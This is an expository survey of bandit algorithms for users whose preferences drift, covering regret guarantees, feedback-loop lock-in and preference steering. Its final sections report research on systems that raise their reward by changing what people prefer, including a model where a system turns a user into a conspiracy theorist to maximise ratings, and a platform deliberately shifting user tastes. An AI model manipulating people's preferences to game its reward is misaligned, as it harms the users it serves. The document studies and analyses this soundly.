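The site uses an epsilon-greedy rule, which mixes exploration and exploitation more simply than UCB or Thompson sampling. It shows the position with the higher click rate so far with probability 1 − ε, and the other with probability ε. In most of the simulations, ε is 0.05.

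Almost every simulated run ends up dominated by one position. Take a reader who starts at +0.30, with weights of 0.15 on the original opinion, 0.70 on the current one and 0.15 on the article. Rossi and colleagues' formulas give these long-run averages:

| What the site mostly shows | Reader's opinion | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in favour (95%) | +0.60 | 77% |
| Articles against (95%) | −0.30 | 63.5% |
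| Both equally, at random | +0.15 | 50% |

Both one-sided outcomes occur in the simulations for this same reader. If early clicks favour articles against, the site shows more of them and the reader comes to agree with them. The reader then clicks on 65% of articles against and 35% of articles in favour, which confirms the site's choice. Given the reader's present opinion, the site is right to show articles against. It could have had a click rate of 77% instead of 63.5%, but this would become apparent only after a long run of articles that currently do badly.

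The lock-in occurs even though each article's direct influence fades quickly. With a weight of 0.70 on the current opinion, an article has lost 97% of that influence ten rounds later. The opinion persists because the site counts old clicks at full weight and so keeps showing articles that reinforce it.

Rossi and colleagues derive the long-run averages by assuming that one position stays ahead throughout. They don't prove that runs settle on one side, but they observe it in simulations, which match the formulas closely. The weights are also assumed, not measured from real readers. A reader with a strong enough original opinion always ends up on their own side, because the site can't move them across zero. The original opinion must be beyond ±0.9 with the weights above, or beyond ±0.45 if it counts for twice as much as the article.

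### What can be proved about arms that rise

Other research covers what any algorithm can guarantee when arms improve with use. An arm is *rising* if its reward never falls and each increase is no larger than the last, as with the styles in the example. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) distinguishes "rested" arms, which change only when the algorithm plays them, from "restless" arms, which change with time whether or not it plays them. These correspond to endogenous and exogenous drift, respectively.

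When rested arms can improve, no algorithm has sublinear regret for every user. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) explains why with a simple example. One arm gives no reward for its first T/2 showings and a reward of 1 each time after that, while the other arms never give any reward. All the arms give identical rewards until the algorithm has shown the improving one T/2 times, which takes half the horizon.

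Even without such sudden jumps, regret can still grow in proportion to T, the number of swipes. Fiandri and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) construct two users who respond identically to a style the first T/2 times they see it. After that, one user's liking levels off and the other's keeps rising. Any algorithm has regret of at least about T/64 with one of them. That is less than one like in a session of 50 swipes, so the result matters only over long periods of use.

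Heidari, Kearns and Roth nevertheless found an algorithm with sublinear regret for rising arms. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that their result uses a different order of quantifiers. For a fixed user, the regret per round approaches zero as T grows. But for any T, there is some user for whom T isn't long enough.

Some researchers guarantee only a share of the best arm's total reward. With k arms, a deterministic algorithm may get only about 1/k of it. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* shows that a randomised algorithm can get about 1/√k. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) refines this share to the order of 1/k^(α/(α+1)), where α here is a number up to 1 that depends on the shape of the reward curves. The new share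 equals the old one at α = 1 and is larger at lower values. With 16 arms and ignoring constants, the guaranteed share is roughly a sixteenth for a deterministic algorithm, a quarter for a randomised one, and two fifths for a randomised one if α is 0.5.

The other approach uses the shape of the curve. R-ed-UCB, the algorithm in *Rising Rested Bandits*, scores an arm by its recent reward plus its recent rate of increase multiplied by the number of rounds in which the arm wasn't shown. Since the increases never grow, this projection can't be too low. If the example user gave exact ratings, R-ed-UCB would switch to B at round 17 instead of round 90. It needs far more data with yes-or-no swipes, because it has to estimate a rise of less than 0.01 per showing from swipes that are each off by about half a like. Fiandri and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, when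 the increases die away quickly, as they do here. They also show that with noisy rewards no algorithm can do better than T^(2/3) in the worst case.

### What is known about Thompson sampling

Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, prove the first regret bounds for Thompson sampling with rested rising arms. Their bound depends on σ, the number of times the best arm must be shown before its average exceeds the average that any other arm would have over the whole horizon. After that, further exposure cannot raise another arm's average above the best arm's, and the problem resembles a stationary one.

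For the example user and a session of 50 rounds, σ is 46, so B would need nearly the whole session to emerge as the better choice. For longer horizons σ rises to 81 and no further, so the theorem gives plain Thompson sampling the same logarithmic regret rate for this user as for one with stationary preferences.

The theorem's rate is reassuring, but its limit on the size of the loss is almost no help, because the bound includes a term of around 10⁴⁰ rounds for this user. That term covers the risk that early dislikes lower the algorithm's belief about B so far that it hardly ever shows B again. Thompson sampling would surely do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

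Forced exploration removes the problem. If the algorithm first shows each style 200 times, B's average reaches 0.80, and the bound on the number of times it shows A becomes on the order of 200 + 100 ln T. The forced phase takes 400 rounds, or eight sessions of 50 swipes. Fiandri and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret at least proportional to σ for some users, so some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

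The theorem assumes that a user's liking for a style rises along a fixed curve with the number of showings, whether the user swipes left or right, and that showing one style doesn't affect liking for another. It doesn't cover a user whose liking grows only after a right swipe, or one who likes style B less as they come to like style A more. Shah and colleagues' impossibility result is for UCB, and they prove nothing about Thompson sampling.

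The rest of the evidence on Thompson sampling comes from simulations, and it is mixed. In a test with 15 rising arms and 100,000 rounds, the plain version had lower regret than R-ed-UCB throughout, although its regret kept rising after other algorithms' regret had leveled off. It also did well at choosing among text classifiers that improve with training. But in the 2024 paper's test with two arms, where the better arm can be identified only after many showings, a version of Thompson sampling that uses only recent rewards took about 100,000 rounds to start reacting. R-ed-UCB did about as well as the other algorithms for the first 20,000 rounds and then outperformed them all.

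Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interests change with clicks. The system shows five items at a time. For about half the items, a click raises the user's interest by a small step and a failure to click lowers it by the same step. For the rest, the effects are reversed. Over 5,000 rounds, Thompson sampling moved the user's interests away from their starting point faster than UCB did, and both moved them faster than random choice. Two systems with perfect information moved them fastest. One had perfect information about the user's current interests, and the other about which items would gain the user's interest most quickly. UCB and Thompson sampling both soon showed only the five items that clicks reinforced most strongly.

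Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, found the same kind of runaway interest with Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and random choice. Adding random noise to the user's interests slowed the growth but didn't stop it. Forgetting, where each interest has some chance of falling back towards its original level in every round, did limit it. They prove that an interest's expected size then stays bounded if the system has settled on a fixed set of items, and their simulations suggest that it also stays bounded when the system hasn't settled.

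### Does more exploration help?

More exploration can prevent early luck from deciding the outcome. The greedy algorithm settles on A for 30% of users like the one in the example, while UCB keeps returning to B and eventually stays with it. The kind of exploration also matters, since random exploration fails in Shah and colleagues' model.

But every exploratory image is also an exposure. Suppose the app shows the example user 25 images in each style to find out which they prefer. Their liking starts at 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B and ends at 0.64 for A and 0.66 for B, so the test has reversed the preference it was meant to measure. The test's averages, 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, don't match the user's liking before or after it. With 100 images in each style, the averages would correctly put B ahead, but only because seeing 100 images of B had made the user like it more.

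When preferences are stationary, exploration loses some likes but leaves the user unchanged. When exposure raises liking, exploration also influences what the user comes to prefer, and whether this benefits the user is a separate question from whether it benefits the algorithm. *Influencing Bandits* (2024), which models users whose preferences shift with what they like and dislike, notes that exploration may lead users to options they then start to prefer, while exploitation may strengthen initially weak preferences.

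Randomness usually slows the drift towards extremes. In Rossi and colleagues' model, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 moves the reader's long-run opinion from +0.60 to +0.40, or from −0.30 to −0.10 if the site has settled on the other side. In the first case, it also lowers the click rate from 77% to 60%, so a site that maximises clicks has no reason to raise ε. Even a completely random feed changes opinions. It moves this reader from +0.30 to +0.15, because an even mix of articles pulls everyone towards the middle.

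Exploration can also speed up the drift. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration may help a system discover the items whose appeal to the user grows fastest with exposure, which it then shows more often. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated a platform that tries a random recommendation every five rounds. These trials temporarily pulled the user's opinion away from its natural level. If a random recommendation happened to get the highest click rate so far, the platform kept showing it, and the population's opinion could shift towards it.

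Field evidence suggests that exploration can have lasting effects even when users' tastes don't change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed users content they would not otherwise have seen. After the campaign ended, the recommender kept showing them a different mix. Among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, its share of recommendations rose by 1.1% to 1.7% relative to its earlier level. The mix changed across 38 categories of content, which fits better with the system having learned from users' responses than with users having formed a habit.

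## Which kinds of preference change can an algorithm be guaranteed against?

Nakashima and colleagues propose handling changing preferences in SwipeGANSpace by giving recent swipes more weight than old ones. This provably works for exogenous drift, which the algorithm does not cause, but it can fail badly for endogenous drift, because the algorithm then follows a change that it is causing. Some algorithms have guarantees for endogenous drift, but each guarantee covers only users who react in a particular way. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no guarantee can cover every user.

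### Keeping up with outside changes

A sliding window averages only the most recent rewards, say the last 200. Discounting shrinks the weight of every past reward by a fixed factor each round, so old swipes count for less and less. In the earlier example, the user's chance of liking a watercolour fell from 90% to 60%. An average of the last 200 showings would be about 0.60, which matches the user's current chance, while the average of all showings was 0.75.

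Garivier and Moulines analysed UCB with a sliding window in 2011. Its regret is of order √(VT ln T) if preferences change abruptly V times in T rounds and the designer sets the window length to suit V. The benchmark is stricter than in standard regret because it switches to the new best arm after every change. Ignoring constants, ten changes in a million rounds would give a regret of about 12,000 likes, or one every 85 rounds. With a change every 50 rounds, the algorithm would lose more than half a like per round, which is too much for the bound to be a useful guarantee. Regret is sublinear only if changes become rarer as the horizon grows.

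Short sessions contain few swipes, so an algorithm that discounts old ones has little data left. If SwipeGANSpace rotated through 16 directions and discounted earlier swipes by 10% per round, each direction would get about three swipes, and the latest would make up about 82% of that direction's weighted average.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proves a linear lower bound on the loss of systems that stop learning. Suppose a fraction f of users reverse their preferences at round T₀, so that each one's favourite arm becomes their worst. A system that keeps choosing by its old model loses at least f × (T − T₀) × Δ on average by round T, where Δ is the mean gap between the new best arm and the old one. If half the users reverse and Δ is 0.4, the average loss is at least 200 likes over the next 1,000 rounds.

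The abstract applies this to "any non-adaptive policy", but the theorem covers only a model frozen at the time of the change. UCB and Thompson sampling keep updating, so the bound doesn't apply to them, though they can still recover slowly. If a user's liking for watercolours falls from 90% to 30% after 600 showings, the average over all showings takes another 1,200 to fall to 50%.

Forgetting everything discards what the system has learned about preferences, most of which may still be valid. A user who switches from wanting short answers to wanting long ones probably still cares about accuracy. PEARL chooses among language models' answers for individual users, using a neural network that summarises each pairing of user and answer in 128 numbers. When a rating is surprising, PEARL raises its uncertainty only along the combination of features involved. If a change affects 5 of the 128 dimensions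 and the system is about equally certain of all of them, uniform forgetting has to add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty to restore the same amount in those 5.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL, which forgets data selectively, on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. After the initial training, they inverted the ratings of half the users. PEARL then averaged 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 for the same system without selective forgetting and 0.542 for random choice. Discounting all the data equally scored 0.616 or lower. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and a version that never explored scored 0.684, so the ability to adapt barely lowered the score.

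The experiment supports selective forgetting only under exogenous drift, because the inverted ratings were the same whichever answers PEARL had chosen. PEARL would also work less well with swipes than with ratings. If a user likes 75% of images and PEARL correctly predicts a 75% chance of a like, a right swipe gives an error of 0.25 and a left swipe an error of 0.75. PEARL reacts whenever an error exceeds its recent average, so it would react to every left swipe even though the user's preferences had not changed.

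### A perfect tracker can still fail

The best possible tracker would know the user's current chance of liking each image and always show the one with the highest chance. Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* that even this tracker can have linear regret, whether repetition lowers or raises liking.

The two example users from earlier sections illustrate both cases. For the first user, seeing A lowers the next response, yet the tracker always shows A, even though alternating would earn more. The second user comes to like what they see, but the tracker always shows them A too, so their liking for B never grows. UCB has less information about the second user than the tracker does, but it does better in the long run because uncertainty in its estimate of B leads it to show B again.

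The tracker's estimate of the user's preferences is correct in every round. It loses because it treats those preferences as fixed, although its next choice will change them. To avoid this, an algorithm has to learn or be given a model of how images change the user, and then compare whole sequences of images.

### One mood for every image

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, give the user a hidden state q between 0 and 1, which we can think of as their mood towards the app. Each arm has a basic appeal r and a level b towards which it pulls the mood. The user likes an image with probability q × r, and after each image the mood becomes

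new q = (1 − λ) × old q + λ × b.

The speed λ is the share of the remaining distance the mood covers in one round. Clickbait would have a high r and a low b. The formula matches the curve that Google's researchers fitted to their advertising data. The algorithm is given λ but not the mood, and it has to estimate r and b from the responses. The benchmark is the best sequence of arms.

If λ is 1, the mood depends only on the last image. The user spoiled by style A fits this case, with r = 1 and b = 0.5 for A, and r = 0.6 and b = 1 for B. Khosravi and colleagues prove that the best sequence then needs at most two arms, shown in alternation, so their algorithm treats each pair of styles as a single option. For this user it can settle on alternating A and B, which the batching method from Arora and colleagues is not designed to do. Its regret is of order K√T for K arms.

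At intermediate speeds, the algorithm first has to separate an arm's appeal from the user's mood:

1. It shows an arm that improves the mood until q is close to 1.
2. It shows the arm under test once and records the response, which reflects r almost alone.
3. It repeats this many times, then shows the tested arm continuously until the mood settles near b, where the chance of a like is about r × b.
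4. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives b, and a planning algorithm computes a sequence from the estimates.

Regret is then of order T^(2/3), multiplied by a factor that depends on λ and K.

When λ is far smaller than 1/T, the mood hardly moves over the T rounds, and a standard bandit algorithm has sublinear regret. The intermediate case, where λ is about 1/T, is unsolved. The mood then changes enough to matter but too slowly to be measured, and Khosravi and colleagues can guarantee only about 63% of the best sequence's reward.

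This model covers fatigue or a loss of trust in the app much better than it covers acquired taste. The mood multiplies every arm's appeal by the same number, so a user who starts out preferring watercolours to neon always will. Outside influences on the mood also weaken the guarantee. If they make it fluctuate by a typical amount σ, the regret bound gains a term σT, which grows linearly with the number of rounds T.

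### When an image affects similar images

Ann and colleagues study a model in which relative tastes can change. It represents images and the user's taste as lists of numbers, as a latent space does, and scores each image by how well it matches the taste. Each image shown strengthens or weakens the user's taste in that image's direction, which also changes the scores of similar images. After n recent images in exactly the same direction, the model multiplies the score of another such image by (1 + n)^γ. For example, three such neon images double the score of another if γ is ½ and halve it if γ is −½.

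A further formula converts scores into probabilities of a like, so the model suits swipes. The algorithm is given γ and the number of recent images that count, but not the original taste. It plans a block of images, shows them all, and updates its estimates only when the block ends. Ann and colleagues prove regret of order √T against the best sequence. In the simpler model without this conversion, their proof improves an earlier bound of order T^(3/4) without changing the algorithm.

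Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, allow the last M images to affect the user in any way, provided the effect is bounded and the algorithm knows the rule it follows. Their regret bound is of order √T plus a separate term roughly proportional to M. The memory term stays separate because a bad history can increase regret for only M rounds. Two users with the same underlying taste but different histories become identical once they have seen the same M images. The algorithm also revises its plan only after its information has grown substantially, which happens a number of times proportional to ln T, so it rarely incurs the regret that a change of plan adds.

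For the user spoiled by A, this algorithm would be given the rule that an A halves the appeal of the next image. It would have to learn only the values 1.0 and 0.6, and would then plan to alternate. Giving it the rule is a strong assumption, though, because a designer is unlikely to know how images change people.

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi et al., 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the user has a hidden state, which each image changes according to fixed linear rules that the algorithm doesn't know. Reward depends on how well the current image fits that state. The main restriction is stability, meaning that an image's influence shrinks geometrically over time, so the algorithm can ignore images shown more than m rounds ago with little error.

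The algorithm shows images in blocks of m + L. The first m clear the effects of the previous block, and the last L provide usable responses. After each block, the algorithm updates its estimates of how recent images combine, then picks the block with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does for single arms. Its regret against the best sequence fixed in advance is of order √T. The previous method for this model had regret of order T^(2/3) because it explored at random first and then never revised its plan.

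A new user has no preferences in this model, since the expected reward comes entirely from combining the current image with earlier ones. A designer could represent a lasting taste by adding an input that never changes.

### Menus and rabbit holes

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies an app that shows a menu of k items in each round, from which the user picks one. The probability that the user picks an item from the menu is proportional to its score. The scores depend on the share of the user's past picks that went to each item, by a rule that the app doesn't know. The app's reward depends on which item the user picks, and the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, as advertising revenue might.

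An obvious benchmark is the best fixed way of choosing menus. Agarwal and Brown prove that for every algorithm, there are cases where regret against this benchmark grows linearly, even if the algorithm is given the exact rule for how the user's scores respond. This is because early choices can be irreversible. Suppose that in the second half of the horizon either neon or watercolour picks will earn money, and nobody knows which. If the menus had promoted the right style from the start, the user would by then strongly prefer it. An algorithm that had promoted both styles, or the wrong one, could not catch up.

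They also rule out comparing the algorithm with the best mix of picks that menus could produce from a fresh user, one whose history is evenly balanced. Producing that mix may change the user enough that the app can no longer produce it.

Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a formula for which mixes are possible. To make the user pick item i with probability xᵢ when its score is fᵢ, the app must include it in this share of menus:

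k × (xᵢ / fᵢ) ÷ the sum of xⱼ / fⱼ over all items.

The mix is possible exactly when no item's share exceeds 1.

An algorithm shows menus of two styles chosen from four, and its target is for the user to pick watercolours half the time and each other style a sixth of the time. If the user is new and scores all styles equally, the target is only just possible, because watercolours must appear in every menu. If a history of neon has left neon with a score of 0.9 and the others with 0.3, the target is impossible, because watercolours would have to appear in 112.5% of menus. The algorithm could still get this user to pick all four styles equally often by putting neon in 20% of menus and each other style in 60%.

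The benchmark in the 2022 paper therefore includes only mixes that some choice of menus can produce from *any* history. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) against the best of these mixes. The app must also keep the user's picks diverse, as measured by entropy, which is highest when the picks are spread evenly.

Diversity makes the problem solvable partly because, if every item always keeps a high enough minimum score, the app can approximately produce any sufficiently even mix whatever the user has picked before. The app never needs to lead the user into a "rabbit hole", where they pick mostly one kind of content and are hard to bring back. For example, a user who has picked neon 1,000 times in a row would have to pick something else 1,000 times before neon's share fell to half.

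This slowness also limits learning. To observe the user in different states, each with at least one item's share 50 percentage points away from its value in the previous state, an algorithm needs at least about 2,200 rounds for 20 states and over 7 million for 40, even if the app can dictate every pick. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm instead observes the user only near an even mix and extrapolates, which works if the scores follow a smooth formula such as a polynomial of limited degree. It would miss a sudden jump in a user's preference for neon once neon passes 60% of their picks.

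The 2024 paper assumes that memory fades by a known factor each round, which makes rabbit holes easier to leave. If memory fades by 5% per round, 14 picks in a row of other images bring neon's share below a half, however long the user has been picking it. When memory is long but fades, and liking for an item rises roughly in line with its share of recent picks, Agarwal and Brown prove sublinear regret against almost every mix. But faster fading doesn't always help the algorithm. When memory covers only a constant number of rounds and the scores can follow any smooth rule, they prove a large lower bound on regret, even against mixes that are always within reach.

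### Mixed causes, and paying people to explore

An app and outside influences can change a user's taste at the same time. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model data in which a share α comes from a drifting outside source and the rest responds to the system's current model. They distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which does best once we count how people respond to it.

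Always showing A is stable for the user spoiled by A, because a user who has just seen an A still likes A better than B. But always showing B is optimal among fixed styles. Repeatedly retraining a system on the latest data moves it towards the stable model, so it could settle on A.

Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining tracks the stable model if people react weakly enough to the system's choices. Each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α) × s, where α is the share of the data that comes from outside the system's influence and s measures how strongly the system's choices feed back into its data. If s is 1.2 and the system causes all the change, retraining may never settle. If a quarter of the data comes from outside, the factor falls to 0.9 and the distance shrinks. Regret then grows only with the total distance that the stable model moves.

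To track the optimal model, an algorithm must deliberately make small variations in the system and see how people respond. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, its regret is of order √T × (1 + the total movement of the optimal model). This is sublinear only if the total movement grows more slowly than √T, and the proof also requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped). Outside data can make the loss more likely to be convex, but drift in that data also moves the optimal model.

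Zhou and colleagues use payments to change users' behaviour. In their model, users arrive one after another and tend to choose arms that earlier users liked. The platform pays users to try each arm until it has identified the best one, then pays them to choose that arm until it has at least half of all likes. After that, the arm's popularity is enough to keep attracting users, so the payments stop. This keeps both regret and payments logarithmic.

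The method works only if popularity reinforces itself quickly enough, but not too quickly. If an arm with x likes attracts users in proportion to x^α, then α must be above 1, or the arm's lead won't last without payments. If the attraction grows faster than any power of x, as an exponential does, no policy can keep both regret and payments sublinear.

### The guarantees side by side

| Source | How preferences change | What the algorithm must know | Benchmark | Order of regret |
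|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window UCB | V abrupt outside changes | Roughly how large V is | Best arm in each round | √(VT ln T) |
| Khosravi and colleagues | One mood moves towards each arm's level at speed λ | λ | Best sequence | K√T for λ near 1, T^(2/3) in the middle range, unsolved near 1/T |
| Ann and colleagues | Recent images strengthen or weaken taste for similar ones | The rule and the memory length | Best sequence | √T |
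| Liu and Jia | Any bounded effect of the last M images | The complete rule | Best sequence | √T, plus a cost proportional to M |
| Hwang and colleagues | A hidden state follows linear rules, and influence fades | A limit on how slowly influence fades | Best sequence fixed in advance | √T |
| Agarwal and Brown, full memory | Picks depend on all past picks | The type of formula behind the scores | Mixes possible from any history | T^(3/4) |
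| Agarwal and Brown, fading memory | Picks depend mostly on recent picks | How fast memory fades | The same, or almost any mix if familiarity raises liking | Sublinear for long memories |
| Lee and Zrnic | Partly in response to the current model, partly from outside | That reactions are weak, or that the loss is convex | Moving stable or optimal model | Total movement of the stable model, or √T × (1 + total movement of the optimal model) |
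| Zhou and colleagues | New users favour arms that others liked | That popularity reinforces itself at a suitable rate | Every user chooses the best arm | ln T, with payments of order ln T |

In the first row, the algorithm does not influence the user. In the other rows it does, and each guarantee is reliable only to the extent that it describes that influence accurately. All the guarantees are also stated in terms of the app's reward, so they can hold whether or not the user benefits.

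### Fifty swipes with one user

A platform could estimate the average speed of drift, λ, from experiments on many users, as Google did for advertisements, but an individual may change faster or slower than average. A single session is probably too short to detect the difference, just as 50 showings were too few to detect the example user's growing liking for style B. Khosravi and colleagues have a method for an unknown λ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with two styles and 50 rounds it can fail for speeds between 0.02 and 0.34 unless the styles pull the mood towards levels at least 0.27 apart.

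The unsolved case is also realistic for a session. If λ is 1/50, the mood moves 2% of the remaining distance with each image and about 64% of the whole distance in 50 images. The theory therefore has no sublinear guarantee for a user whose response to the app shifts substantially within one session.

The assumption of stable dynamics requires the effects of past images to fade. The pull of one face on the next fades quickly enough, but the effects of choosing may barely fade within one session. Even moderate fading leaves few swipes to learn from. If an image's influence falls by 10% per round, it takes 22 images to fall below a tenth of its original strength. With m = 22, the first block in Hwang and colleagues' method leaves 28 usable swipes. The algorithm would have to estimate 352 numbers from those swipes if it described each image by 4 directions, and 5,632 if it used 16.

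Some preference changes reverse within a session, as one SwipeGANSpace participant reported. A user put off by the first face, however, may not recover. If taste depends on all past picks, a user whose 40 picks so far were all neon needs 40 other picks to bring neon's share down to half, but the session has only 10 left.

Agarwal and Brown also note that their problem becomes an ordinary bandit when the menu contains one item, because the user has to pick it. Their results therefore don't describe someone who swipes yes or no on single images. They come closer to describing someone who picks the best of several variants from a generator. SwipeGANSpace's comparisons fall in between, since one of the two options is always the previous face.

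The published formulas give meaningless values for horizons as short as 50 swipes. Khosravi and colleagues' algorithm uses T, K and λ to choose how accurately to estimate each arm. For 50 swipes, two styles and λ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of error of about 1.5 for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate a regret bound on the order of 215 for a typical user whose ratings they inverted, but that user can lose at most 33 over the 33 interactions.

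Liu and Jia give all the constants in their bound, so it can be calculated for specific cases. For images described by 4 directions, a memory of one image, and noise as large as that of swipes, the bound on regret over 50 rounds is about 365, with 95% confidence. Rewards in this calculation lie between −1 and 1, so regret couldn't exceed 100 even without the guarantee. Actual regret would probably be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

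A platform could pool data from all its users to learn a general rule for how images tend to change taste, then treat that rule as known for each new user, as Liu and Jia's theorem requires. PEARL pooled data in a similar way, learning from 1,500 people at once so that it could apply what it learned about some of them to others with similar profiles. The theorem does not apply to users who react differently from the rest.

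Following one user for longer provides more swipes, but it also gives outside influences more time to change the user's taste. Even without such influences, Liu and Jia's bound allows a loss of about 0.13 per round after a million rounds. Someone who swipes 50 times a day would take about 55 years to reach that many.

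## Does low regret protect the user from being steered?

None of the regret bounds so far limits how much an app may change its user. Regret is measured in reward, which in a swipe app means likes, and likes depend on what the user prefers at that moment. If preferences are stationary, an algorithm can get more likes only by finding out what the user already likes, so low regret and good service largely coincide. If images can change preferences, the algorithm can also get more likes by steering the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

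Standard regret doesn't measure steering, because it compares the alternatives in each round using the user's tastes at that point. Policy regret measures lost reward better but can protect the user less. Its benchmark includes the likes the user would have given if their tastes had changed, so an algorithm that leaves those tastes alone can get fewer likes than the benchmark. This happened to the app that kept showing style A, the user's original favourite, when the user could have come to like style B more.

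Likes can also rise while the user comes to like most styles less. Suppose a user likes images in each of ten styles 60% of the time. After months of being shown neon images, they like neon 90% of the time and the other nine styles 30% of the time. By showing neon, the app now gets 0.9 likes per image instead of 0.6. But the user's average chance of liking an image across all ten styles has fallen from 60% to 36%, and regret doesn't measure that drop.

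*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) is one of the few studies of recommender systems that define regret as what a person lost by following a recommendation, rather than the platform's loss from making a poor one.

### A bandit built to change people

A bandit can have low regret without protecting users, most clearly when it is explicitly designed to change their preferences. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir study a platform that tries to make as many people as possible prefer one arm, as an advertiser might. We can call that arm neon and the other watercolours.

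The model represents the population as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each preference. The chance that the next visitor prefers neon is the share of neon balls. The platform knows which style the visitor prefers and chooses an image. If the visitor likes the image, a ball of that image's colour goes into the urn. Otherwise, a ball of the other colour does. As the balls accumulate, each new one changes the shares less, so the population becomes harder to influence.

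Suppose neon lovers like 70% of neon images and 10% of watercolours, while watercolour lovers like 30% of neon images and 50% of watercolours. To add neon balls as fast as possible, the platform compares two chances for each kind of visitor:

- For a neon lover, a neon image adds a neon ball 70% of the time. A watercolour adds one 90% of the time, because that is how often the visitor dislikes it.
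- For a watercolour lover, a neon image adds a neon ball 30% of the time and a watercolour adds one 50% of the time.

The best way to make people prefer neon is therefore to show everyone watercolours. In general, the platform should show neon to a given kind of visitor only if their chances of liking the two styles add up to more than 1. Nadkarni and colleagues prove that this rule maximises both the expected gain in each round and the long-run share of people who prefer neon. Their formulas give these long-run averages for the example:

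| What the platform shows | People who prefer neon | Images liked |
|---|---|---|
| Neon to everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Each visitor's preferred style | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Watercolours to everyone | 83% | 17% |

In this model, regret is how many fewer new neon balls a rule adds than the best rule would have added from the same population. Showing everyone watercolours therefore has zero regret, even though visitors dislike five out of six images.

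If the platform doesn't know how much each group likes each style, it can use Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each of the four chances and applies the rule to those values. Nadkarni and colleagues give a regret bound of order ln T, the same rate as for an ordinary bandit with stationary preferences. The proof has a gap, because it treats the share of neon lovers who see neon as a constant between 0 and 1. As the algorithm learns the best rule, that share should approach 0 or 1, and the bound then grows without limit. But the simulations support the conclusion. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling did much better than an algorithm that explores for a fixed period and then commits, even when that period had the best possible length.

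Like standard regret, this measure takes the current population as given, so it can understate the lasting effect of early mistakes. In the example, a deficit of one neon ball in an urn of ten grows to about six balls after 1,000 rounds. That is only 0.6% of the urn by then, so the platform still comes very close to its goal.

The model describes a stream of visitors whose types the platform can see, rather than a single user of an image generator, and its regret bounds cover only two types. In simulations with three, four and five types, about 80% of the population ended up with the chosen preference, but no regret bound covers those cases. Nadkarni and colleagues do not fit the model to data on real people. They also point out that showing people things they dislike may drive them to a rival platform. A platform that cared only about its own popularity would show each visitor their preferred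 style.

The example shows that low regret means success at whatever goal the designer chose, even if that goal is to change people's preferences. Most apps are designed to increase likes or time spent, not to give users a particular taste, so it matters whether those goals also reward steering.

### When likes are the goal

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse an AI system that can change the preferences by which people judge it. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does. A person's original reward function can therefore score what the system does after their preferences have changed.

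In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Originally, Bob rates each round with conspiracy theories at −100 and each round without them at 10. Once influenced, he rates a round with them at 100 and a round without them at −100. The totals over 50 rounds depend on whether we use Bob's original or influenced ratings.

| Who scores the 50 rounds | Conspiracy theories every time | None |
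|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | 4,800 | 500 |
| The original Bob | −5,000 | 500 |
| The influenced Bob | 5,000 | −5,000 |

A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever there are at least three rounds, because doing so loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one. Maximising total likes in a swipe app is the same kind of goal, and so is minimising policy regret against the best sequence of images.

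Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and a change that the system can cause but not undo. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, then influencing the person maximises the system's reward over a long enough horizon. For example, if the system loses 10 likes while changing a user's taste and then raises the rate of likes from 0.60 to 0.65, it recovers the lost likes after 200 swipes. A 50-swipe session is too short for this, but an app that keeps a profile across sessions has more time.

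Swipes also let the algorithm steer a user while losing less reward than in Bob's case. The original Bob can give a rating of −100, while a user's worst response to an image is a left swipe, worth 0. The algorithm therefore loses no more reward when a user finds an image repellent than when they find it slightly boring.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that optimizes only for the next response gains nothing by giving up a like now to make the user easier to please later. But it will serve clickbait, which gets clicks but later leaves users disillusioned. Longer horizons take that later effect into account, which is one reason YouTube tried them, but they also let the system benefit from slower kinds of influence.

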